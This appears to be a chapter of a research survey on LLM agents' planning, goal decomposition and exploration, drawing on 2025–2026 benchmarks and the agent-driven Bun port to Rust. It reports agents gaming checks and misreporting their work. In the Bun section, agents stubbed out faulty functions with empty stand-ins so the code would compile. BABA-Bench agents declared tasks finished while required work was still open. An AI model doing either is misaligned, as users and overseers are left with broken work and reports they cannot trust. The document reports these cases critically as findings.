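One way to keep a plan consistent with the world is to make the agent predict something it can check. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa et al., 2026) describes a harness in which the agent plans a series of conditions instead of actions. One condition might be that a runner's average pace has been calculated. The agent chooses an action to make the next condition true, then checks the result against that condition. If the condition does not hold, the agent tries another action, and it rewrites the rest of the plan only after repeated failures.

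On a travel-planning benchmark, this harness met every hard requirement, such as the budget, in 93.8% of plans, 19.4 points more than a rival system that used a larger model. Because the models differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks. The method also depends on the agent choosing the right conditions to predict. If it does not predict whether a hotel is open, the checks will not reveal that the hotel is closed.

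### Acting on observed facts or on assumptions

Sometimes an agent has never seen part of its situation. It can plan only as far as its observations reach, or fill the gaps with assumptions and plan all the way to the goal. Huang and colleagues compared these two strategies in mazes of nine rooms. The agent knew which room it was in and which room held a coin, but not how the rooms connected. A cautious agent relied only on connections it had observed, so it moved into an unexplored room, looked around and planned again. A bold agent guessed the whole map, planned a route to the coin, and replanned when it ran into a wall.

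In some runs, the bold agents also received ten statistics about the mazes, such as the fact that room 2 lay directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. Three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, each attempted 100 mazes and solved nearly all of them when they wrote the actions themselves. The strategies differed in how often they had to run the model and how often an attempt failed. These are averages over the three models:

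| Strategy | Model runs per maze | Failed attempts per maze |
|---|---|---|
| Observed facts only | 4.4 | 0.04 |
| Assumptions, no statistics | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Assumptions, with statistics | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Assumptions with statistics, then observed facts after some failures | 2.9 | 1.1 |

With the statistics, the bold agents needed about 40% fewer model runs than the cautious ones, though they still failed more often. Without the statistics, guessing saved few runs and often failed. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend caution when an agent has little information about its surroundings or when failures have serious consequences, as in a laboratory procedure. Bold planning suits familiar surroundings where mistakes are easy to undo, such as a well-known website.

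Results were similar on household tasks without any statistics, because models can already predict roughly where people keep things. DeepSeek-Flash averaged 3.8 runs per task when it made assumptions and 5.7 when it didn't, but making assumptions led to about twice as many failed attempts. Gemini-3-Flash was an exception, with slightly fewer runs when it didn't make assumptions, but it attempted only ten tasks.

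The bold agents also relied too heavily on the statistics. This was clearest in a variant where the model wrote a formal description of the maze and a conventional program found the route. The models often wrote likely connections into the description as if they were certain. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put back a connection it had already found to be missing. With the statistics, it made 0.79 moves per maze that contradicted known facts, up from 0.47 without them. The statistics were exactly right on average because they were calculated from the same 100 mazes. Unreliable information would presumably do more harm, but the experiment did not test this.

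### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

The mazes illustrate a limit that better reasoning cannot remove. Suppose two mazes look identical from the starting room, but the coin is behind the left door in the first and the right door in the second. The agent has the same history *h* in both, so the probability that it writes any given reasoning *z* and then chooses the left door does not depend on which maze it is in. If it chooses the left door with overall probability *q*, it will be right with probability *q* in the first maze and 1 − *q* in the second. Longer reasoning can change *q*, but any gain in one maze is an equal loss in the other.

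In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a single plan solved 98% to 100% of the mazes when the agents had the complete map, but the same models needed about four attempts on average when they had to guess the connections. The cautious agents also needed facts about the maze. They had to see each room along the route, so they averaged 3.1 model runs when the coin was two moves away and 6.6 when it was five or six moves away.

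The limit applies only to facts that don't follow from what the agent already knows. A chess player can find a winning move just by thinking, because the rules and the position determine it. An agent that can read all of a program's code could in principle work out what the program will do, though running it is usually quicker. An agent that seems to be missing a fact may therefore be able to work it out with more reasoning.

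Defenders of reasoning can also reply that agents rarely start from complete ignorance. If the coin is behind the left door in nine out of ten such mazes, an agent that knows this can be right 90% of the time without looking. Such knowledge also shortens a search. If a coin is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, an agent will open 4.5 rooms on average, counting the one with the coin. If the coin is in the kitchen half the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other seven rooms, an agent that starts with the kitchen will open an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 rooms.

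This reply is good, and the maze results support it. In the variant with formal descriptions, the statistics reduced failures from wrong assumptions by 42% to 46%. Reasoning can also help an agent explore by deciding which missing fact to look for first.

But an agent with prior knowledge still needs to make observations, though fewer, and the knowledge helps only if the agent is willing to abandon it when observations contradict it. If the coin is never in the kitchen, an agent that looks there first and then moves on will open five rooms on average, barely more than an agent with no prior knowledge. An agent that is certain the coin is in the kitchen may never find it. This danger is greatest when a new task resembles familiar ones but works differently, as a game with unexplained rules may.

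## Breaking a goal into parts, and work that resists it

A plan for a large goal usually decomposes it, which means dividing it into smaller goals that an agent can work on and check separately. An agent organizing a conference might book a hall, hire a caterer, invite speakers and sell tickets. Each job takes up less of the context window than the whole conference would, and the agent can tell more easily whether it has booked a hall than whether the conference will be good.

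Breaking a goal into parts can help an agent when the route is unknown, because a goal that nobody has reached may consist of parts the agent already knows how to do. But the agent still has to work out how to divide the goal, and the parts of some goals depend on each other so closely that the agent cannot finish them one at a time.

### Dividing in advance, on failure, or among agents

The simplest method is to list all the parts first, then work through them in order. A person can read and correct the list before the agent acts on it. But the list contains only what the model could foresee. If it turns out that the hall requires clients to use its own caterer, the step "hire a caterer" was wrong from the start, but an agent that keeps to its list will still hire one.

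An agent can also wait to divide a job until it has failed to do it in one step, which adds detail to the plan only where the work is hard. For example, it tries "sell tickets" as a single step and leaves it whole if that works. If "invite speakers" fails, the agent splits it into finding addresses, writing letters and agreeing on dates, then splits any of those that fail.

This method depends on the agent noticing that it has failed, since otherwise it has no reason to divide the task. Agents often don't notice. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as advocates for patients. In 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs, the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open. Only 219 reached the limit on actions.

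An agent can also give the parts to other agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, describes how OpenHands, an open-source system, does this. The main agent calls a tool with a written brief and the type of helper needed, such as one for web research. The harness then starts a separate conversation, with its own record, for that part. Several helpers can run at once, and helpers can delegate to other helpers. After each run, another model can read the record and either stop the work or send a further instruction.

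Each helper has its own conversation, so it may lack information the main agent has learned. An agent that takes over half-finished code often has to work out again what the previous agent had learned, which *Handoff Debt* (2026) calls a rediscovery cost.

Good instructions can reduce the waste. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes delegation rules from one agent's instructions. Each delegated part must be concrete, self-contained and useful to the main task. The main agent should keep any job that its own next step depends on, because it would otherwise have to wait for the result. Helpers that edit code must write to different files, and the main agent reviews and combines their changes. These rules describe a good part well, but they give no method for finding one in a goal that has no obvious parts.

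### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon's 1962 essay, the source of the safe with clicking dials, also suggests when dividing a goal into parts should work. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within each part are much stronger than the links between parts.

One of his illustrations was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Heat passes slowly through the walls between rooms and quickly through the thin partitions within each room. If every corner of the building starts at a different temperature, each room will settle at a single temperature within hours, but the whole building will take days. Someone who wants to know what happens in one room this afternoon can ignore the others. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their overall temperature.

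Dividing a goal between agents is useful when each part depends on only a few facts from the others. In planning an event, for example, the caterer needs a few facts about the hall booking, such as the date, the address, the number of guests and the size of the kitchen. If those facts fit in a short note, one agent can handle the hall and another the food. If the agent handling the food would need everything the other agent learned about the hall, dividing the work saves very little.

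Simon showed how large the saving from breaking a task into parts can be with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Tempus assembles a watch in one go, and whenever the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

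Suppose each added piece carries a 1% risk of interruption. Tempus finishes a whole watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4 times in 100,000. Hora finishes a unit without interruption with probability 0.99^10, or about 90% of the time. Counting lost work, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million pieces for each finished watch, and Hora about 1,200.

Hora's method works because his watches meet three conditions. The units have few links between them, so a unit that works on its own also works in the watch. He can check each unit, because a finished one holds together. He also knows in advance which units to build and in what order to join them.

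*BABA-Bench* shows how much that last condition matters. Giving agents a verified route through each case raised the share of cases completed in full from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could carry out nearly all of the steps, so most of their failures came from not finding the right ones. Reasoning helped them find a route. With reasoning turned down, Gemini completed only 10.6% of cases and Muse Spark only 17.0%. The verified route supplied both the steps and their order, so the experiment cannot show which the agents were missing.

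Professional work often fails to meet the other conditions too. In *DeliverBench* (2026) projects, the data, assumptions and conclusions in earlier files constrain later calculations and documents. New materials and client decisions also arrive while the agent is working, so nobody could write down the full order of work at the start.

### How errors multiply

The chance of failure grows with the number of parts, just as it does with the number of steps, even when the parts are completely separate. An agent that completes each of ten independent parts 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). To finish the whole project 90% of the time, it would have to complete each part about 99% of the time.

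Links between parts make this worse. The agent might book a cheap hall for 200 people. The booking is valid and passes its check, but weeks later the agent finds that the hall allows only one caterer, who can't serve more than 120. If an early choice rules out a later part in this way one time in five, the chance of finishing falls to 0.8 × 35%, or 28%.

Checking and repairing each part raises the chance that the whole project succeeds. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If it always detects a failure and gets one more try with the same chance, each part succeeds 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99% of the time, and all ten succeed about 90% of the time. If it misses half of the failures, each part succeeds 94.5% of the time, and all ten succeed only 57% of the time.

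| Ten parts, each with a 90% chance at the first try | Chance of finishing all ten |
|---|---|
| No checks | 35% |
| No checks, and an early choice rules out a later part one time in five | 28% |
| One retry, with a check that catches half of the failures | 57% |
| One retry, with a perfect check | 90% |
| One retry and a perfect check, with the same risk from the early choice | 72% |
| As above, but the agent goes back and corrects half of the bad early choices | 81% |

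Even a perfect check on each part would miss the problem with the hall, because the booking was correct by its own standard. The agent has to trace the caterer's problem back to the hall, find another hall, and redo everything that depended on the first. Repairs like this lengthen the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long record may reflect those failures rather than a demanding task.

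The table also assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that repeats the same mistake gains less from retrying. If half of its retries succeed, even a perfect check raises the chance of finishing to only 60%.

### The same subtasks, alone and inside a project

An agent can fail at whole projects simply because it often fails at individual subtasks. Suppose a test has 32 projects with five subtasks each, and an agent completes 40% of the subtasks. If each success is independent of the others, the agent has about a 1% chance (0.4^5) of finishing a given project and about a 72% chance of finishing none of the 32. A score of zero would therefore be weak evidence that the subtasks interfered with each other.

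A better test would give the agent the same subtasks twice, once on their own and once as part of a whole project. If the agent did worse in the project, the difficulty of the subtasks could not explain the gap.

Mistakes in earlier parts might have spoiled the material that later parts needed. The agent might also have lost track of information as the record grew, which can happen even when the parts are unrelated. The comparison alone could not separate these explanations. Better checks between parts would help with the first problem, and better memory would help with the second.

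Tests made of separate tasks would not detect either problem. Deng and Chen (2026) make this criticism of programming benchmarks in *EvoClaw*. Most of these benchmarks give the agent one isolated task at a time, whereas real teams keep extending the same code and have to preserve what it already does.

Agents often fail even single everyday tasks. In *EverydayBench* (2026), only 32.3% of the 1,771 runs passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best result, passing 54.55% of tasks. To pass, an agent needed an overall score of at least 85% and an acceptable score on every component. Average scores were often high, but one weak component was enough to fail a task.

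### Why the Bun port divided well

The translation of Bun, a large program, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 2026 came close to meeting all of Hora's conditions. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been causing crashes.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

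The goal was unusually easy to check, because the new program had to behave like the old one. Bun already had tests with more than a million individual checks. They were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun itself used, so they could test the Rust version without being rewritten. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor, because it let the tests serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any correct version must pass. If the agents had written new tests as they went, those tests might have contained the agents' own misunderstandings.

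The code also came with its own divisions. Sumner's agents changed the unit of work as the job went on:

1. They translated 1,448 Zig files into Rust files, and reviewers compared each new file with the original.
2. They corrected errors from the compiler, working through one crate at a time. A crate is the unit that Rust compiles.
3. They got Bun's main commands to run without crashing.
4. They worked through the test files that still failed.

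At each stage, one copy of Claude did the work, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how common patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Agents then read the whole program to determine how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. The results went into two shared guides, which contained, in Simon's terms, the few facts that every part needed to know about the rest. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before using it on every file.

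Most of the trouble Sumner describes during the port came from links between parts. Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo each other's work. One set unsaved changes aside, another brought them back, and a third erased them. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and split the agents across four copies of the code.

Fitting the translated files together was harder. Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 crates so that it would compile faster. Two crates can't depend on each other, because the compiler would have to build each one before the other. An agent looking at a single crate can't fix a circular dependency, so Sumner ran one process to decide where all the code involved should go and another to move it. The move exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner could divide among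 the agents because most of the remaining work lay within individual crates.

The checks weren't perfect either. When Sumner asked the agents to make every crate compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing useful. He then instructed the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and within hours the agents stopped using them.

The finished program passed the entire test suite on six platforms, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. Users and developers still found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, an agent had written a temporary limit on stored filenames and left a note to replace it in a later phase, but it was never replaced. It lowered the maximum from 8.4 million long filenames to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Most of the other faults came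 from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

The port is strong evidence that agents can complete a huge job once it is divided, but much weaker evidence that they can divide it themselves. Sumner chose to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, and he set the order of the stages. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong.

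### Freelance projects and research work

Most paid work doesn't come with a way to check each step. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents 240 real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Of the failed projects, 45.6% contained work below a professional standard, 35.7% were incomplete or in the wrong form, and a smaller share had files that contradicted each other.

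The categories describe what was wrong with the finished files, which isn't enough to determine where the agent went wrong. Only the contradictory files clearly indicate a problem with the links between parts. Poor quality may come from a lack of taste or skill, but an early mistake can also make everything after it worse. An agent might leave a project incomplete because it couldn't do one part, or because it stopped too soon, as many did in *BABA-Bench*.

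Agents now complete far more of these projects than they did. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise may be so sharp partly because errors compound across the parts of a project. If every project had ten independent parts, an agent would need to complete about 69% of parts to finish 2.5% of projects, and about 92% to finish 41.3%. Real projects are not so uniform, but the example shows how steady improvement on individual parts can appear as a sudden rise in the share of projects finished.

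Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks that its own staff do, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and roughly the information that a new employee would receive, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Even so, Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two newest, and again none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

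The October failures had more than one cause. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style when it designed a graphic, but its chart was so crowded that readers would have struggled to follow it. An Epoch designer made a simple chart from the same request. The model had the context it needed, and the task was a single piece of work, so the most likely explanation is poor taste. More subtasks and checks would not have helped unless one of the checks could detect clutter.

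GPT-6 Astra's worst mistake looks more like a failure to connect one part of the work with another. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its write-up then wrongly presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A step that checked surprising results against the settings might have caught the error, but someone would have had to think of adding it. The mistake could also have come from poor scientific judgement, since an experienced researcher would be suspicious of so many empty answers.

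Missing context may account for other failures. A new employee can ask a colleague what a chart is for or show someone a draft, but the agents could do neither. Hong and colleagues give examples of failures without counting how many came from each cause. They report that agents did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. For example, the agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Epoch has already removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt.

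## Exploration by trial and error

Sumner's agents could read all of Bun's code and tests, so they rarely had to try something just to find out what would happen. An agent in an unfamiliar game or laboratory has to do this constantly, because it can't work out the missing facts by reasoning alone.

Exploration means acting to gain information, even when another action looks more likely to succeed immediately, while exploitation means doing what already seems to work best. The two compete because every attempt takes time or money, and an agent can't use the same attempt to test a new method and apply a proven one.

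### What a test is worth

Suppose an agent has two methods for repairing one kind of fault. Method A works 60% of the time and method B 50%, but the agent doesn't know this. It tries each once, then always uses whichever has the better success rate so far.

There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A fails on its first try and B succeeds, which leaves A with an average of 0. B's average can fall but never reach 0, because its one success stays in the record, so the agent will never try A again, however often B fails. Over the next thousand faults, it will repair about 500 instead of the 600 it would repair with A.

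The true figure is higher than 20%. Both methods fail at first in another 20% of cases. If the agent breaks ties at random, it keeps trying both until one succeeds, then stays with that one for good. B succeeds first in 5 of 11 such cases, which adds 9 percentage points. A few runs in which both methods succeed at first also end with B. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent has stopped collecting evidence about A.

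The remedy is to keep testing. If the agent picks a method at random on one attempt in ten, it will eventually learn that A is better, and from then on it loses about 5 repairs per thousand to the random picks. The agent that never tests loses at least 20 per thousand, averaged over all its runs.

Decision theorists measure a test's worth by its value of information, which is the result an agent can expect if it learns the test's outcome before choosing, minus the result it can expect if it chooses immediately. Suppose a familiar method works 50% of the time, and a new one works either 80% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. The new method's expected success rate is 45%, so a greedy agent never tries it.

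Trying the new method once costs 0.05 successes on average. But it succeeds 45% of the time, and a success raises its expected rate to 72%, so the agent should then switch. After a failure, the agent goes back to the familiar method. Its expected rate on each later attempt is

0.45 × 0.72 + 0.55 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60

instead of 0.50. If 20 attempts remain after the test, the test brings in 20 × 0.10 − 0.05 = 1.95 extra successes. If none remain, it is a pure loss, so agents should generally explore early. A test is also worthless if no possible result would change what the agent does next.

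This calculation requires a list of options and a probability for each result. An agent that doesn't know the path to its goal often has neither, so researchers mostly judge exploration by watching what agents do.

### Telling exploration errors from exploitation errors

An agent can fail because it looked in too few places or because it made poor use of what it found, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, built a task that distinguishes these errors. The agent moves around a grid and sees only which neighbouring cells it can enter. Some cells contain subtasks, and many of these count as done only if the agent visits them after finishing certain others. The subtasks have random names such as D7UX, so the agent can't use general knowledge to infer their order.

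At every move, a program works out which destinations would be useful:

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No known subtask is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The final subtask is ready | Its cell | Exploitation error |
| Other subtasks are ready, and no cells are left to visit | Their cells | Exploitation error |
| Other subtasks are ready, and some cells are unvisited | Both | Both |

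A move is wasted if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule isn't enough when there are several destinations, because an agent could shuttle between two of them forever and always be getting closer to one. The program therefore also keeps a score of redundant movement since the agent last made progress:

*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*

Here *c* is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, *e* counts each use of a connection between two cells after the first two uses, and *n* counts each visit to a cell after the first two visits. When there are several destinations, any move that raises *S* is an error unless it makes progress. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of an explored corridor and steps up, back, down and back again has been in the middle cell three times. Its last step raises *n* from 0 to 1, so it counts as an error. The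 program divides the number of errors of each kind by the number of moves on which that kind of error was possible.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A straight line relating each model's success rate to the logarithm of its exploration error accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947). For exploitation error, R² was 0.006.

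The close fit doesn't show that better exploration caused the success. A stronger model may explore better but also remember more and make fewer mistakes, and any of these could help it succeed. Part of the connection also comes from the task's design, because an agent can't complete a subtask it hasn't found. The figure of 0.006 doesn't mean that exploitation is unimportant either, since an agent can handle the few subtasks it finds perfectly and still fail because it never finds the rest.

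Experiments that change how an agent explores are better evidence. GPT-4.1 made fewer exploration errors when instructed to prioritize unvisited cells, and it succeeded more often than when it was instructed to exploit, instructed to balance exploration and exploitation, or given no strategy. In another experiment, a new harness listed the visited cells, the unvisited cells within reach and the subtasks that were ready after each move, all of which the model could have worked out from its own record. With these lists, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. But its exploitation error also fell, from 0.160 to 0.044, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

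Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite didn't fit this pattern in a smaller experiment, where the subtasks had meaningful names from cooking. With these names, its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241, but its success rate stayed at 25%. GPT-4.1 explored better with the same names, and its success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Better exploration probably helps agents succeed on this task, but the R² is a poor estimate of how much exploration would matter on other tasks.

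### The element-combining game

Errors on a grid show when an agent wastes a move, but not how it chooses among new moves. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, studied that choice with the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to make new ones. Only 3,452 (1.3%) of the 259,560 possible pairs of the game's 720 elements produce anything.

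Four models made 500 attempts each, and the researchers compared them with records from 29,493 human players:

| Player | Average number of elements discovered in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

o1 was the only one of the four with training in lengthy reasoning. In a further test, DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did about as well as people.

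Pan and colleagues looked for two strategies in the choices. One favours elements that the player has seldom used. They measured this uncertainty as √(log *T* / (*t* + 1)), where *T* is the number of attempts so far and *t* the number that used the element, which is nearly the same formula as FLARE's bonus for rarely simulated actions. The other strategy favours empowerment, meaning combinations likely to open up many more. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so a player who makes "human" gains far more. The empowerment of a pair is

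*E*(pair) = P(the pair works) × Σ P(the result is *i*) × *E*(*i*)

where the sum runs over all elements *i*, and *E*(*i*) reflects how much element *i* makes possible later.

People considered both uncertainty and empowerment when choosing what to try. The models other than o1 relied almost entirely on uncertainty, while o1 gave even more weight to empowerment than people did. Making the models' outputs more random led them to try more new pairs, but most of these produced nothing. Explicit advice about strategy raised GPT-4o's average only to 43, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

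To find out why, Pan and colleagues examined the internal activity of LLaMA 3.1 70B, which processes text through a series of layers. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break this activity into simpler features, and looked for features that tracked each quantity. Uncertainty showed up most strongly in layer 2, the model's eventual choice in layer 1, and empowerment only in layer 72. They concluded that such models "think too fast", settling on a choice before processing its long-term value.

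This explanation is plausible but not well established. If the model chooses mostly by uncertainty, features that track uncertainty in early layers will also predict the choice, even if the model hasn't made it yet. When the researchers switched off the empowerment feature, the model's choices depended on empowerment even less than before, so the choice must have been at least partly open at that layer. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect o1 in the same way. Recipes for the game are also easy to find online, so o1 may have remembered some of them.

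All these models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Pan and colleagues add that GPT-4o wrote much briefer reasoning than DeepSeek, which repeatedly reviewed its past attempts. This suggested that training in reasoning might improve exploration.

### Newer models choosing their own experiments

Later results partly confirm this. In January 2025, *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* reported that only three of the models it tested, including o1-mini, explored better than a random agent. By 2026, some models could choose experiments well enough to learn an unfamiliar system.

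*ExplorationBench* (2026) tested ten models in two artificial worlds. One of them, AlienCode, is a small programming language with 31 rules to discover and a misleading manual. For example, a program that should print 100 prints 127. Each model read the manual and some worked examples, ran its own test programs in four rounds, and then wrote programs for 70 new tasks without being able to run them.

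No model solved more than 15.7% of the tasks before running tests. After running them, Claude Opus 5 reached 89.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.1% in the best of three runs. Models given the same number of turns but no test results solved between 0.5% and 11.0%, so longer reasoning alone did not explain the improvement.

Choosing the tests also seemed to matter. Nine of the ten models did worse when they were given the tests and results from their own best run and couldn't choose any tests themselves. Part of that gap may be luck, because the best of three runs with self-chosen tests was compared with a single replay. Luck plays a large role in these worlds, where Kimi K3 reached 79.0% in its best run and 5.7% in its worst.

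Another way to judge exploration is to compare the experiments a model chooses with random ones. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents experiment to find the laws of invented worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they chose than with random ones, while open models gained little from choosing. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) used puzzles about which objects set off a detector, and found that models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. The best human explorers beat the models on rules that required two objects together.

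Using more of a budget doesn't guarantee better exploration. On the 80 discovery problems in *Unsatz* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used 93% of its budget and solved 48, while DeepSeek and Kimi models used about 90% of theirs and solved roughly a third as many.

Models may also explore less than people when they choose what to learn. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. In each round, a player chose one of six potions, guessed its recipe, and learned only whether the guess was right. People gradually explored and learned to make various potions. Most models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and reasoning step by step helped only a little.

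This shows a difference in inclination more than in ability. The players didn't know that a test on every potion would follow, so repeating a known recipe was a good way to collect successes. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. But an agent with this inclination would be a poor choice for work that aims to find something new.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about how agents choose experiments. Agents had to find out which of several variables directly affect an outcome. Suppose X changes Z, and Z changes the outcome. An agent that changes X will see the outcome change and may conclude that X affects it directly. To check this, the agent has to hold Z fixed while changing X. Liu and colleagues gave the variables meaningless names so that agents couldn't guess the answer from them.

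One model found the right structure in 14 of 15 cases when given data from properly controlled experiments, but in only 9 when given the same amount of data from poorly controlled ones. In the version with linear effects, the researchers traced 94.4% of the errors they could attribute to experimental design, rather than to later inference. Multiplying the budget by 125 raised success from 17% to 78%, but even then agents ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. They mostly used the extra budget to test more variables.

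The 94.4% figure probably overstates how much of the problem is a failure of exploration. In 80% of the attempts in which agents had stored observations, they already had enough data to identify the direct causes but never did the necessary analysis. Basic statistical tools considerably improved the results of several models. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates the two abilities more cleanly, and finds that extended reasoning makes models much better at drawing conclusions from evidence but only modestly better at choosing which evidence to collect.

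### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

An agent can choose its tests carefully and still go wrong if it judges them by how close they bring it to the goal. For example, a robot in a maze might start ten metres from the exit in a straight line. One corridor runs towards the exit but ends at a wall two metres short of it. The only open route first takes the robot farther away, to 14 metres from the exit, before turning back.

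A search that keeps the attempts ending closest to the exit will soon be filled with robots stuck at the wall, two metres away. To get any closer, it would first have to select an attempt that ends 14 metres away over one that ends at two. The objective is deceptive, meaning that the steps that raise the score lead away from the solution. This is like a dial on Simon's safe clicking at a wrong setting. Lookahead would help an agent with a map, but this robot has no map. Any search that follows an automatic score can get stuck in the same way.

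The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a radical answer in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), which was to ignore the distance to the exit altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards an attempt for ending somewhere new. The novelty of an attempt *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar attempts so far:

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ distance(*x*, *xᵢ*)

where *x*₁ to *xₖ* are those attempts, and the distance is measured between the places where the robots stopped. Suppose *k* is 3. A robot that stops at the wall, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from earlier robots, scores 0.2. A robot that stops in an empty part of the maze, 3, 4 and 5 metres from its nearest predecessors, scores 4, even if it is farther from the exit. The search keeps the second robot and varies its behaviour to produce the next attempts. Once the dead end is full, stopping there earns almost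 nothing, and the search moves on.

Lehman and Stanley found that in a maze with dead ends, novelty search nearly always reached the exit, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit nearly always failed.

The result doesn't mean that goals are useless. A walled maze has a limited number of places to stop, so a search for new ones must eventually find the exit. Without the outer wall, a robot could keep reaching new places forever by driving away from the maze. The space of possible computer programs is similarly open, since almost any random change produces a new program but very few produce a useful one. Lehman and Stanley also had to choose how to measure novelty. Comparing stopping places is an obvious choice in a maze, but there is no equally obvious choice for scientific ideas.

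### Intelligent Go-Explore

A language model might be able to judge which discoveries are new in an interesting way. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one to make this judgment within Go-Explore, an older method that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. The archive prevents two common failures: forgetting how to return to a promising place, and starting to explore again before getting there.

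In the older method, programmers had to write rules for each game that determined which situations were worth saving and revisiting, and the program then acted at random. Lu and colleagues' version gives these choices to the model:

1. The archive starts with only the initial situation.
2. The model reads the archive and picks the situation most likely to lead to a solution or to further discoveries.
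3. The harness restores that situation.
4. The model takes a small number of actions from there, with a list of the actions it has already tried in that situation.
5. The model judges whether each new situation is interestingly new, meaning that it is relevant to the task or could be a stepping stone to something else. If so, the harness saves it.
6. The process repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of attempts.

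In larger environments, saving everything and then having the model remove what isn't interesting works better, because old discoveries would otherwise clutter the archive.

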